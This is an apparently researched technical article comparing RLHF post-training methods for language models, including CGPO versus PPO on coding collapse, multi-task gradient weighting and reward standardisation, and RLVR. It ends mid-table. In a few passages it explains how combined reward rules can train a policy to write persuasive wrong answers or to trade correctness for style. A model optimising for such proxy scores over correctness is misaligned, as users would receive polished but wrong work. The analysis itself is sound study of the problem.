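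Xu and colleagues also trained CRPG for 600 steps without any of the judges, changing nothing else. Its scores on the coding tests without examples began to fall markedly after about 180 steps, much as they had under PPO. Its scores on the coding tests with four examples rose, as did those on MATH and GSM8K, but by less than with the judges.

The run without judges is the paper's best evidence that the judges protected the coding scores. It kept CGPO's separate reward models, comparison with a baseline response and limits on drift, but its coding scores still fell. As under PPO, they fell only when the prompt had no examples, so the cause can't be specific to PPO.

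The table compares the three runs.

| | PPO | CRPG without judges | CRPG with judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for code | one model for all tasks | helpfulness model | helpfulness model |
| Trainer uses unit tests and reference answers | no | no | yes |
| Coding scores without examples | fell almost to zero | fell after about 180 steps | rose |
| MATH and GSM8K | rose | rose | rose most |

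The researchers removed every judge at once, so it is unclear which ones protected coding ability. The coding judge is the obvious candidate because it is the only one that runs programs, but confirming this would require a run with only that judge removed. Other judges could have helped indirectly by discouraging a style of answer that the policy would otherwise have carried over to code.

The DPO baseline also had no judges, but it did not collapse. It trained on a fixed set of preference pairs, so training could not keep generating new responses and reinforcing the ones that scored highest. Judges seem to matter most when the policy trains for hundreds of steps on its own responses, scored by a learned reward.

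Their effect on mathematics was smaller. CRPG finished two points above PPO on both MATH and GSM8K. On the 5,000 MATH problems, two points is about 100 more correct answers, which is unlikely to be luck in the choice of problems but could be luck in the training run. The gain is also specific to familiar kinds of problem, since both benchmarks supplied training prompts. The training problems for code came from APPS, so HumanEval and MBPP test whether the improvement carries over to other collections.

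### Was PPO given a fair chance?

PPO had several disadvantages apart from its algorithm, the first of which was its reward model. That model was trained on pooled data that included the engagement pairs, which could have affected how it scored programs. In CGPO, the engagement model never scored a program. Coding ability also declined in the run without judges, so a separate helpfulness model was not enough to prevent the decline, but PPO's pooled model may have made it start earlier or go further.

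The researchers also adjusted CGPO's settings for each task, but they don't mention doing so for the PPO baseline. PPO might have done better if they had limited drift more tightly on coding prompts or stopped training earlier.

The most important difference is that CGPO's training checked whether programs passed their tests and whether mathematical answers were correct, while PPO relied only on the reward model's scores. A method that uses unit tests should beat one that doesn't, regardless of how good its update rule is.

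A fairer baseline would have included the judges' verdicts in PPO's reward, for example by setting the reward to zero whenever a response failed a judge, as CRPG does. Xu and colleagues ran no such baseline. Its coding scores would have helped show whether the tests alone were enough to prevent the collapse or whether CGPO's update rules matter too.

Llama 3 suggests that PPO need not damage coding ability. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*, Meta trained the instruction-tuned version with supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO. InfoQ (2024) reported that PPO and DPO improved its performance on coding and reasoning, but this trade-press summary does not separate the effects of the two methods, so it can't show that PPO helped. Still, Meta evidently used PPO on this family of models and released a version that could write code. Xu and colleagues built their helpfulness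 reward model from the 70-billion-parameter instruct version.

### Code can still get worse with the judges in place

CGPO's result also depends on where training starts. Xu and colleagues ran CRPG, with its judges, from the supervised model, the warm-up model and the DPO baseline, which had been trained for 14,000 steps.

Starting from the warm-up model gave better results than starting from the supervised model on every benchmark except GSM8K. The researchers attribute this to a reward model passing on only part of the information in its preference pairs, so the policy benefits from first training directly on the pairs.

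The DPO baseline was stronger than the warm-up model on most tests. On HumanEval without examples, it scored 59% before CRPG training, compared with 15% for the warm-up model. But CRPG finished no higher when it started from the DPO baseline than from either of the other two starting points. Late in that run, scores dropped markedly on MATH, the ARC science questions, a measure of helpfulness and both coding tests with four examples.

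That drop matters because it occurred with all the judges active. A coding judge checks each response to a training prompt, but it does not check whether the policy has become worse at programming. The drop also appeared with four examples in the prompt, which make a misunderstanding about format less likely. It may therefore be a better example of lost coding skill than the far larger collapse under PPO.

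Xu and colleagues suggest that long DPO training leaves the policy too settled in its answers to explore alternatives. This would explain why the policy stopped improving, but it's less clear why it would get worse. The judges can only choose among the policy's responses. If those responses are similar, the reward model's preferences may determine most of the update, including preferences that have little to do with correctness.

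PPO was not run from the other starting points. It would be useful to know whether it also ruins the DPO baseline's answers, since that model already wrote usable code much more often when given no examples.

### Gains and losses on the other tasks

Developers would not accept a method that protects code by making the model worse at conversation or less safe, so the table gives the remaining scores relevant to this. AlpacaEval-2 has 805 prompts, and Arena-Hard has 500 that are more demanding. The AlpacaEval-2 score is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins against GPT-4 Preview, which is also the judge. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. Lower is better on the last two rows.

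| Test | Supervised | Warm-up | DPO | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval-2, comparisons won | 10.9 | 13.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 18.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 13.6 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 16.8 |
| IFEval | 71 | 75 | 79 | 81 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| TruthfulQA | 57 | 59 | 63 | 65 | 64 | 66 | 63 |
| Engagement | 50 | 59 | 71 | 81 | 81 | 72 | 79 |
| Unsafe answers | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
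| False refusals | 18 | 16 | 17 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

The abstract of the CGPO paper claims improvements of 7.4% on AlpacaEval-2 and 12.5% on Arena-Hard, along with consistent gains in mathematics and coding. The 12.5 is CRRAFT's lead over PPO in points. The 7.4 matches no difference between AlpacaEval-2 scores in the table, where CRPG leads PPO by 1.1 points and CRRAFT leads PPO by 18.4. That figure may be a slip or a leftover from an earlier draft.

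The larger problem is that a developer must choose between CRRAFT, which has the highest chat scores, and CRPG, which has the highest scores on code and mathematics. CRPG scores 76% on HumanEval without examples but has only a small advantage over PPO on AlpacaEval-2. CRRAFT makes the large gain in chat but scores six points lower than CRPG on each of the two coding tests without examples.

The scores don't support the paper's further claim that CRPG and CRRAFT significantly outperform DPO and PPO on all benchmarks. On MBPP with four examples, CRRAFT scores below both baselines and CRPG only ties with PPO. CRRAFT is nine points behind PPO on engagement, and CRPG is one point behind it on TruthfulQA. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, all the models trained past the warm-up scored 75%.

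CRPG gave unsafe answers to 5% of the adversarial prompts, up from 3% for the warm-up model, and wrongly refused 4% of innocent requests, down from 16%. CODPO, by contrast, had 1% unsafe answers and 24% false refusals. As Xu and colleagues report, CRPG had the best result on refusals and CODPO the best on unsafe answers, but each had the worst result on the other measure. Both models had the same safety and false refusal judges, so those judges did not remove the trade-off between caution and helpfulness. CRRAFT did better than the warm-up model on both measures.

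CODPO's results suggest that judges alone do not prevent losses in ability. Its IFEval score fell from 75% to 70%, slightly below the supervised model, even though one of its judges checks whether responses follow this sort of instruction. On code, it kept the warm-up model's score on MBPP without examples, but with four examples it lost two points on MBPP and three on HumanEval. The paper describes CODPO as matching or beating DPO and PPO on everything except IFEval, but it also trails PPO by 7.5 points on Arena-Hard.

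The abstract's claim that CGPO needs no extensive tuning is also generous. For each task, a developer has to choose a reward model, a set of judges, a limit on drift, a number of responses and a weight in the combined update. This may be easier than balancing a weighted sum of rewards, but the experiment did not measure how much work either approach took.

### How far to trust single runs

The main table gives one result for each method, and Xu and colleagues do not report repeated runs with different random seeds. Only Arena-Hard has error ranges. CRPG scored 31.2 ± 2.2 on it and PPO scored 24.3 ± 1.8, a difference larger than the stated error. Differences of one or two points elsewhere in the table are much less certain, because a second run of the same method could easily change them.

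The fall in the coding score under PPO, from 51% to 0.2%, is too large to be ordinary variation between runs. The score also declined under CRPG without judges, which partly repeats the result with a different algorithm and reward model. However, both runs used the same starting model, prompts and evaluation scripts, so a quirk in any of these, such as a script that was unusually strict about code blocks, would have affected both.

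No outside group appears to have published a replication of the comparison. An exact replication would need Meta's annotated safety data, its records of how users responded to a chatbot, and enough computing power to train a 70-billion-parameter model several times. Replicating only the coding result would take much less, because APPS, HumanEval, MBPP and the preference pairs for mathematics and code all come from public collections, and a smaller model would do. Such a study should repeat each run a few times and publish the programs along with the scores.

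## What happens when several tasks' updates are added together?

A model trained on several tasks uses the same parameters for all of them, so an update that helps one task can harm another. CGPO gives each task its own reward model and judges, so the tasks don't have to share one way of scoring responses. It then adds the tasks' updates together, using weights that the developer fixes in advance. Later experiments show that such a sum can favour a task that is hardly improving. A minor reward, such as one for brevity, can also outweigh correctness, even when a gate is meant to prioritise correctness.

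### Separate rewards, shared weights

At each step, CGPO goes through the tasks one at a time. For each task, it draws a batch of that task's prompts and samples as many responses per prompt as the developer has set for the task. It scores the responses with the task's own reward model and judges, applies the task's own limit on drift, and computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the task's reward fastest. It then adds up the gradients:

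$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha \sum_{l} \rho_l\, g_l$$

Here *w* stands for the model's weights, α is the learning rate, *g_l* is the gradient of task *l*, and ρ_l is that task's preset weight.

Xu and colleagues designed CGPO so that no single mixture of rewards has to suit both harmless and dangerous prompts. The helpfulness model never scores answers to harmful requests.

They also claim that optimising each task independently avoids compromises with the goals of other tasks. This holds for the scores, but the tasks share the same weights, so their updates can still conflict. For a small step, the change in a task's reward is proportional to the dot product of its own gradient and the combined update (multiply the matching entries and add the results). Suppose a model had two weights, with gradients of (1, 0) for code and (−0.5, 1) for chat. The code update alone would improve code by 1, but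 the sum of the two gradients, (0.5, 1), would improve it by only 0.5. If the chat gradient were three times as long, the sum would be (−0.5, 3), and code would get worse by 0.5, even if every reward model and judge had scored every response correctly.

Computing the gradients separately does not prevent this. With a policy gradient method such as CRPG, adding them gives the same update as one mixed batch in which each prompt uses its own task's scoring and weight.

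In CGPO's results, false refusals fell under CRPG but unsafe answers rose, even though general chat and harmful requests had different reward models and judges. Both rates depend on how readily the same weights produce a refusal, so the two tasks' updates may have conflicted. A safety judge that missed some unsafe answers would also explain the rise.

The developer still has to tune task weights and per-task settings, but no longer a mixture of rewards. They can choose most of the settings one task at a time, but must choose the task weights together because only their relative sizes matter. Xu and colleagues describe adjusting these weights automatically as a promising next step.

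### A larger gradient does not mean more learning

Giving every task the same weight treats the tasks equally only if their gradients are about the same length. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) found large differences in length between tasks. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion, using GRPO and rule-based rewards.

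One mixture combined contest-style programming, MATH, questions about financial reports (FinQA) and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine a few given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. The other contained only mathematics: basic arithmetic, MATH and a harder collection called DeepScaleR. Each task was equally likely to supply a prompt, regardless of the size of its dataset.

On the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared length of the code gradient was up to 15 times that of the MATH gradient. In the mathematics mixture, the squared length of the arithmetic gradient was up to 33 times that of the other tasks' gradients. The arithmetic gradient was therefore up to about 5.7 times as long, which in effect gave arithmetic a learning rate up to 5.7 times as high as the others.

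This would be reasonable if the tasks with long gradients were also learning the most, but Wu and colleagues found that they were not. They compared each task's average training reward shortly before and shortly after several points in the run. Code had the longest gradient throughout but one of the smallest gains. Among the three mathematics tasks, arithmetic still had the longest gradient in the second half of training but gained the least, having made its progress early.

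One experiment drew more prompts from tasks with longer gradients, which should raise average accuracy if gradient length is a good guide to learning. Average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.7 points, and rose by 0.9 points in the sixth. On the 7-billion-parameter model, code improved from 49.2% to 50.7%, but Countdown dropped from 59% to 53%.

The cause of the imbalance is unclear. Response length and accuracy did not explain it. Within one task, larger advantages went with larger gradients, but advantages of the same size produced much smaller gradients on MATH than on FinQA. In CGPO, CRPG puts every task's reward on a scale from 0 to 1 to make scores comparable across prompts. If the finding carries over to CGPO, tasks with comparable rewards will still produce gradients of different sizes, so weighting the tasks equally will not give them equal influence.

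The study doesn't establish how much harm the imbalance does. Wu and colleagues leave corrections to later work, so they didn't test whether the other tasks would learn more if the gradients were made equal. Programming may be so hard that even a large gradient produces little progress, in which case shrinking it would slow learning on code without necessarily helping MATH. To save computation, they also measured the gradient only in the model's last attention block, which is one part of one layer.

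### Rescaling the gradients

Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO) changes how the gradients are combined. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, built it on an older method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which chooses the weights afresh at every step:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\Big\| \sum_i \alpha_i\, g_i \Big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1,\;\; \alpha_i \ge 0$$

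The shortest weighted average of the gradients is either zero, in which case no small step can improve every objective at once, or a direction that improves them all. When MGDA gives every objective some weight, it improves them all by the same amount. Li and colleagues regard this as a drawback, because an objective that has nearly converged then limits progress on one that is still far from converging.

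GAPO therefore divides each gradient by its length raised to a power *p* before solving the same problem. Each task's improvement is then proportional to the length of its original gradient if *p* is 1, and to the square of that length if *p* is 2. The table applies each rule to the example above with the longer chat gradient, where the code gradient is (1, 0) and the chat gradient is (−1.5, 3). Only the signs and the ratio within a row matter, because the learning rate can rescale any row.

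| Rule | Change in code | Change in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | −0.50 | +9.75 |
| MGDA | +0.59 | +0.59 |
| GAPO, *p* = 1 | +0.28 | +0.93 |
| GAPO, *p* = 2 | +0.05 | +0.59 |

Plain addition makes code worse, while the other three rules improve both tasks. GAPO favours chat on the assumption that an objective with a longer gradient has more left to gain. That assumption failed when Wu and colleagues compared different tasks. In their setting, GAPO would have kept favouring arithmetic after it had stopped improving much, though with *p* = 1 the bias would be milder than under plain addition.

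Li and colleagues tested GAPO on helpfulness and harmlessness in conversation, not on code or mathematics. They trained Mistral-7B with PPO, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. On prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, GAPO with *p* = 1 scored 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness, compared with 7.34 and 5.94 for MGDA. These scores appear to come from the reward and cost models used in training, so they are weaker evidence than human ratings. Storing a full gradient for every objective takes a lot of memory, and Li and colleagues used only the last layer's gradients to choose the weights.

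### Giving more weight to the weakest task

Task weights can also follow results instead of gradients. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, start from a constraint on the tasks themselves: maximise the average reward while keeping the rewards of any two tasks within a distance ε of each other. In the strictest case, where ε is zero, they turn this into

$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{z}\; \sum_k z_k\, J_k(\theta)$$

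where *J_k* is the average reward on task *k*, less a KL penalty, and the task weights *z_k* add up to 1. The sum is smallest when all the weight is on the task with the lowest reward, so training concentrates on the worst task.

This worked badly when followed literally. The weights jumped from one task to another, and Countdown got almost no training for long stretches. Ramesh and colleagues therefore base the weights on *I_k* + λ*J_k*, where *I_k* is the change in the task's GRPO objective after the latest update. A task's weight increases when this sum is low. If two tasks have the same reward but only one is improving, the one that has stalled gets more training. A higher λ makes the method concentrate more on the worst-performing task.

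GRPO can also skew the balance between tasks, because a prompt gives no training signal when all its answers earn the same reward. Suppose two tasks each supply 100 prompts, and 70 of the first task's prompts and 20 of the second's give no signal. The first task supplies only 30 of the 110 useful prompts, or 27%, although the developer intended half. Multi-Task GRPO estimates how often each task's prompts give no signal, draws extra prompts to compensate, and keeps sampling until the useful prompts match the intended shares or it reaches a limit on attempts.

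The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, logic puzzles and puzzles about finding the rule that transforms one string into another. Accuracy on the worst task was 16 to 28 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, and about 6 points higher than with DAPO, a version of GRPO that discards wasted prompts and draws replacements without regard to task. Average accuracy also improved with three tasks, but with nine, raising λ helped the worst task and lowered the average.

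Another test trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a mix of MATH, the string puzzles and science questions. The model did worst on the string puzzles, where Multi-Task GRPO beat DAPO by 12.6 points. Multi-Task GRPO reached 25% accuracy in 5.5 hours, compared with 13.3 hours for DAPO.

None of these mixtures included code or open conversation, and a program could check every answer, so it is fairly meaningful to call one task the worst. It is harder to say whether 40% correct on competition mathematics is worse than a score of 0.6 from a judge of creative writing. A method that equalises such scores may give a task more training only because its scoring is strict.

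### Several rewards within one task

The methods above determine how much each task counts. A task may also have several rewards, and how they are combined affects what the task contributes to the shared update.

Like Constrained GRPO, GDPO standardises each reward separately within a group before adding them, but it uses fixed weights instead of multipliers. It then standardises the totals again across the whole batch, with all the tasks together. MO-GRPO also standardises before adding. CorrGRPO also accounts for correlation between rewards, because two rewards that measure nearly the same thing would otherwise count twice.

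As in ordinary GRPO, standardising can magnify differences too small to matter. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) show the effect on a single model trained on equal shares of mathematics, code, instruction following and writing. They gave each task a primary reward, which measures success at the task, and one or two secondary rewards.

| Task | Primary reward | Secondary rewards |
|---|---|---|
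| Mathematics | 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0 | length |
| Code | share of unit tests passed | length |
| Instruction following | weighted share of criteria met, checked by a program | length |
| Writing | weighted share of criteria met, according to a judge model | length, reward model score |

All these secondary rewards are gated by the primary reward. A response keeps them in full if its primary reward is at least 0.5. Otherwise, none of them can exceed the primary reward, so a wrong answer in mathematics gets nothing for being short. Instruction following also has one ungated reward, a judge's score on a further criterion. Every reward has a weight of 1.

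The length reward is 1 for any response up to a reference length, usually the average length of the starting model's own successful answers to that prompt. For longer responses, the reward falls slowly at first and reaches 0 at twice the reference length. A response 10% over the reference length scores 0.99.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, all of them correct, and one is 10% too long. The primary reward is the same for all eight, so it contributes nothing. The length rewards are 1 for seven answers and 0.99 for the long one. Their standard deviation is 0.0035, and the long answer lies 0.00875 below the mean, so its standardised score is −2.47. On another problem, four answers are correct with full length rewards and four are wrong. Each wrong answer gets −0.94 for correctness and −0.94 for length, a total of −1.87. The correct but slightly long answer to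 the first problem is therefore penalised more than the wrong answers to the second.

The gate cannot prevent this because it acts only on responses that fail. Late in training with GDPO, 16% of the mathematics groups that contributed to the update contained only correct answers, and in those groups the update favoured some answers over others only because of their length.

### Keeping or dropping the secondary rewards

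Leng and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, dropping the secondary rewards, on three models, and in each case mathematics improved but writing got worse. On Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters, the average mathematics score rose by 7.9 points and the code score by 1.8, while the writing score fell by 5.3. On the other two models, mathematics rose by about nine points and writing fell by between four and nine.

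The gain in mathematics probably comes from letting the model write longer solutions to hard problems. The reference length is based on the untrained model's correct answers, which may be too short for problems it has yet to learn. On writing tasks, the reward model's score seems to capture some of what the benchmarks measure, so dropping it lowers benchmark performance.

Halving the weight of the secondary rewards raised the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score by only 1.9 points. In a group of correct answers, length is the only reward that varies, so it still determines their ranking even at a smaller weight.

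### How CONCUR changes the scores

CONCUR keeps the secondary rewards but changes their standardised scores as little as possible to meet two conditions. A response with a higher primary reward must not get a lower secondary score, and all responses with a perfect primary reward must get the same one. Formally, it replaces a group's scores *z* with the nearest scores *v* that meet both conditions:

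$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_{v}\, \| v - z \|^2$$

CONCUR first replaces the scores of all the perfect responses with their average. It then goes through the group from the lowest primary reward to the highest and, wherever a secondary score is lower than the one before it, averages neighbouring scores until the scores never fall.

The table gives scores for four invented programs written for the same prompt. Each total is the program's length score plus its standardised unit-test score.

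| Tests passed | Length score | After averaging perfect programs | After correcting the order | Total under GDPO | Total under CONCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.15 | −0.71 | −1.46 |
| 75% | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.15 | −1.16 | −0.41 |
| 100% | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.88 | 0.93 |
| 100% | −0.80 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.93 |

GDPO scores the program that passes half its tests above the one that passes three quarters, because the first program is shorter. It also gives almost no credit to the longer of the two working programs. CONCUR ranks the programs by their test results and treats the two working programs alike.

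In mathematics, if a group contains both right and wrong answers, length only strengthens the contrast between them, by a factor between 1 and 2. If every answer is correct, length has no effect. Leng and colleagues prove that CONCUR never reverses the primary order within a group, as long as all the other rewards are gated. The extra criterion in instruction following is not gated, so it can still reverse that order.

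The default version, CONCUR-T, always treats perfect responses alike. A second version, CONCUR-A, uses a secondary reward to rank them if that reward has so far agreed with the primary one more often than it has disagreed.

### Results on the four tasks

Leng and colleagues trained each model for 300 steps, with 512 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. They tested the resulting models on 15 benchmarks, six in mathematics and three in each of the other areas. The overall column averages all 15, so mathematics counts twice as much as any other area.

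| Model | Training | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Writing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GDPO | 41.3 | 59.0 | 67.6 | 62.3 | 54.3 |
| | no secondary rewards | 49.2 | 60.9 | 67.0 | 57.0 | 56.7 |
| | CONCUR-T | 48.8 | 59.1 | 68.2 | 68.6 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GDPO | 46.6 | 61.6 | 70.7 | 66.2 | 58.4 |
| | no secondary rewards | 55.5 | 62.7 | 67.2 | 61.6 | 60.5 |
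| | CONCUR-T | 56.4 | 63.2 | 70.5 | 73.6 | 64.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT | GDPO | 50.2 | 54.8 | 55.7 | 58.6 | 53.9 |
| | no secondary rewards | 59.4 | 62.4 | 58.0 | 49.9 | 57.8 |
| | CONCUR-T | 56.5 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 59.1 |

CONCUR-T beat GDPO by more than four points overall on every model, and CONCUR-A scored within a point of CONCUR-T. Most of the gain came from mathematics and writing. Code scores hardly changed on the smaller Qwen model and rose by 6.4 points on OLMo.

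Judged only on mathematics and code, dropping the secondary rewards worked about as well as CONCUR on the Qwen models and better on OLMo. CONCUR's main advantage is that it gets most of the improvement in those two areas without the loss in writing.

Its writing scores need some caution, because the judge that scored the benchmarks also supplied the primary reward for writing in training. Under a second judge from another model family, the gain over GDPO shrank from 6.3 to 2.2 points on the smaller Qwen model, from 7.4 to 5.6 on the larger one and from 2.9 to 0.9 on OLMo. All the results come from the same mixture of tasks, and Leng and colleagues report only one for each method on each model, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

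A version that only corrected the order raised writing scores by at least 4.5 points over GDPO but did not improve mathematics scores, because the gate already guarantees the order there. Treating all perfect responses the same raised mathematics scores by at least 6.6 points.

This happened while mathematics had less influence on the update under CONCUR-T. A task's share of the batch's squared advantages roughly measures its influence, and late in training the share for mathematics was 24% to 28% under GDPO and 10% to 18% under CONCUR-T. As with the gradients Wu and colleagues measured, a larger share of the update did not mean more progress. Much of what GDPO added for mathematics pushed the model to be brief.

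The comparison also tested Multi-Task GRPO beyond the purely checkable tasks it was designed for. Its overall score was 1.2 points below GDPO's on each of the Qwen models and 2.8 points above it on OLMo. Although it generated more responses per step than the other methods, it scored well below CONCUR on the Qwen models. Multi-Task GRPO shifts weight between tasks, which can't correct a reward that favours the wrong responses within a task.

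### What this suggests about CGPO's gate

Leng and colleagues did not test CGPO, so its behaviour can only be inferred from its update rules. CGPO's gate is harder than theirs because a response that fails any judge loses its whole reward. CRPG then subtracts an average but does not divide by the standard deviation. Within a task, a wrong answer that fails its judge can therefore never score above a correct one, and a difference of 0.01 between two correct answers stays at 0.01. CRPG thus avoids the fault in the eight-answer example.

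CGPO still uses the helpfulness model to rank correct answers. Two comparisons in *CONCUR* suggest that this ranking could matter. GRPO without division by the standard deviation still scored at least six points lower in mathematics than the run without secondary rewards. PAPO, which uses the secondary rewards only to rank passing responses, is the tested method closest to CGPO's design. It had the lowest mathematics score of the seven existing methods on all three models.

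Both comparisons ranked correct answers by length. A helpfulness model might rank them better, for example by scoring a sound derivation above a lucky guess, so the losses may not occur in CGPO.

CODPO looks more exposed, because it forms a preference pair even when every response to a prompt passes. The DPO loss doesn't depend on how far apart the pair's reward model scores are, so a gap of 0.01 between two correct solutions produces as strong a training signal as a gap of 3. This may be one reason CODPO was the weakest of CGPO's three variants on code and mathematics, but no experiment has isolated this effect.

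The natural test would be to run CRPG with the same reward for every correct program and every correct mathematical answer, while the reward model still ranks responses in general chat. A chat response passes the judges if they find no false refusal or factual error, so the reward model still has a lot of quality to assess. It has less to assess in a program that passes a thorough set of tests, because that program already does most of what the user asked for.

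## Is a verifiable reward enough without a constraint?

For mathematics and code, rewarding an answer only for passing its check seems to be enough. Tülu 3, DeepSeek-R1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models were all trained on mathematics without a preference score. For instructions that a script can check, such as a word limit, a reward for passing can make the writing worse, and NVIDIA's researchers restored the preference score, using a gate much like CGPO's. Xu and colleagues report no run that used the verdict alone as the reward, so the evidence comes from other experiments.

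### Four ways to combine a verdict with a preference score

Let *v* be 1 if a response passes its check and 0 if it fails, and let *r* be its preference score on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares four rules using invented answers to one algebra problem. The fluent answers have *r* = 0.9 and the clumsy ones have *r* = 0.2.

| Rule | Fluent, wrong | Clumsy, wrong | Clumsy, right | Fluent, right |
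|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone: *v* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Product: *v* × *r* | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Penalty of 1 for failure: *r* − (1 − *v*) | −0.1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Weighted sum, half each: 0.5*v* + 0.5*r* | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.95 |

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the verdict alone. Multiplying the verdict by the reward model's score gives CGPO's rule as CRPG applies it, except for the allowance for drift.

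The penalty and the weighted sum produce identical advantages under GRPO, because the gaps between answers in the penalty row are exactly twice those in the sum row and GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Both can rank a fluent wrong answer above a clumsy right one if the verdict counts for too little. With a penalty of 0.5, the fluent wrong answer would earn 0.4 and the clumsy right one 0.2. In the weighted sum, the verdict needs more than 41% of the weight to rank the right answer higher. Even when the verdict counts heavily, both rules reward fluency among wrong answers, so they train the policy to write more persuasive wrong answers to problems it can't solve.

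The product is zero for wrong answers, but CRPG can still make a clumsy right answer less likely. Here that answer's reward of 0.2 is below the row's average of 0.275, so its advantage is −0.075. Under the verdict alone, both right answers get an advantage of +0.5, but training then does not favour the one that a reader would find easier to follow.

### When the product stops acting as a constraint

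Formally, CGPO seeks to maximise the reward while requiring every response to pass every judge. CRPG approximates this by maximising the average of the product. Xu and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the share of failing responses shrinks towards zero as training continues. The proof covers the case where the best policy for this objective never fails a judge.

When the reward is the product of a pass/fail verdict and a preference score, a high preference score can make up for failures on problems that the policy only sometimes solves. Suppose one policy passes 80% of the time with an average preference score of 0.5 on the answers that pass, and another passes 60% of the time with an average of 0.8. The average reward is 0.40 for the first policy and 0.48 for the second, so training would favour the second policy, which has a more pleasing style but a quarter fewer correct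 answers. Training on the verdict alone would favour the first. A constraint is supposed to prevent this trade of correctness for style.

If every passing response had the same preference score, the product would be a constant multiple of the verdict. RLVR is therefore CGPO's rule without a ranking of passing responses, and the practical question is whether that ranking improves results.

### Tülu 3 and the first RLVR recipe

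The Allen Institute for AI introduced the name RLVR in *Tulu 3* (2024). The method keeps the usual RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, and puts the result of a check in place of the reward model's score:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,10\,v(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A correct answer receives a reward of 10, a value the researchers chose after pilot runs, and a wrong one receives 0. They first trained their models with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then applied RLVR with PPO. The RLVR stage used about 30,000 prompts, none of which were coding tasks: 7,473 from GSM8K, 7,500 from MATH and 14,973 with checkable instructions.

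The table gives scores before and after the RLVR stage for models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. A HumanEval problem counts as solved here if any of ten attempts passes.

| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| HumanEval, ten attempts | 83.9 | 83.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
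| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 68.2 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.1 | 55.0 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Safety, average of six tests | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

The gains are modest, and they nearly disappear at 70 billion parameters. At that size, GSM8K scores were already close to their ceiling, and the KL divergence stayed below 1 throughout the run, so training hardly changed the model. A change of answer format is a less likely explanation for these gains than for CRPG's 61-point gain on HumanEval, because the mathematics training prompts contained worked examples and the MATH checker looked for the answer in three ways. The researchers had found that this more tolerant checking alone could raise a model's MATH score by up to 10 points.

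The model kept its coding ability after PPO in this recipe. The training was much lighter than in the CGPO experiment and included no code, and a score over ten attempts can hide a loss of reliability. Still, the result fits the view that the learned reward did more damage than PPO itself in the CGPO experiment.

Safety scores fell the most. On one set of jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its safety training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score dropped from 69.7 to 62.0 after RLVR. DPO had already caused a larger drop, from the supervised model's 88.3 to 69.7. The table may make RLVR look better than it is, because the researchers chose the final 8-billion-parameter model from many checkpoints by its MATH and IFEval scores. Some runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K but did worse on other tests.

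The Tülu 3 team also ran the closest published test to the one missing from the CGPO paper. In separate runs on GSM8K, they added the reward model's score to the verdict. The verdict alone gave better GSM8K scores, and the combination made the average over all benchmarks noisier. This is evidence against adding the two signals, but not against multiplying them as CGPO does, and it comes from one easy benchmark. A reward model did help in another way, as PPO's value function worked best when initialised from one instead of from the policy.

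### One task after another

DeepSeek-R1's developers checked mathematics and code with programs, used learned rewards for general prompts, and trained on all the tasks together. For *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained on the tasks in sequence. A script can check a mathematical answer almost instantly, but running a program against its tests takes much longer, so a mixed batch waits for its slowest part. Training in sequence also lets the developer choose the response length and other settings for each task. The NVIDIA team started from Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They used GRPO without a KL penalty and made one update per batch of new responses.

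The table's columns show the scores of the 8-billion-parameter model that always reasons before answering, after each successive training stage. LiveCodeBench contains recent programming contest problems, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether the model can fix reported bugs in real software projects.

| Test | Supervised | Preference reward | Instructions | Mathematics | Code | Bug fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
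| Arena-Hard | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 85.8 |
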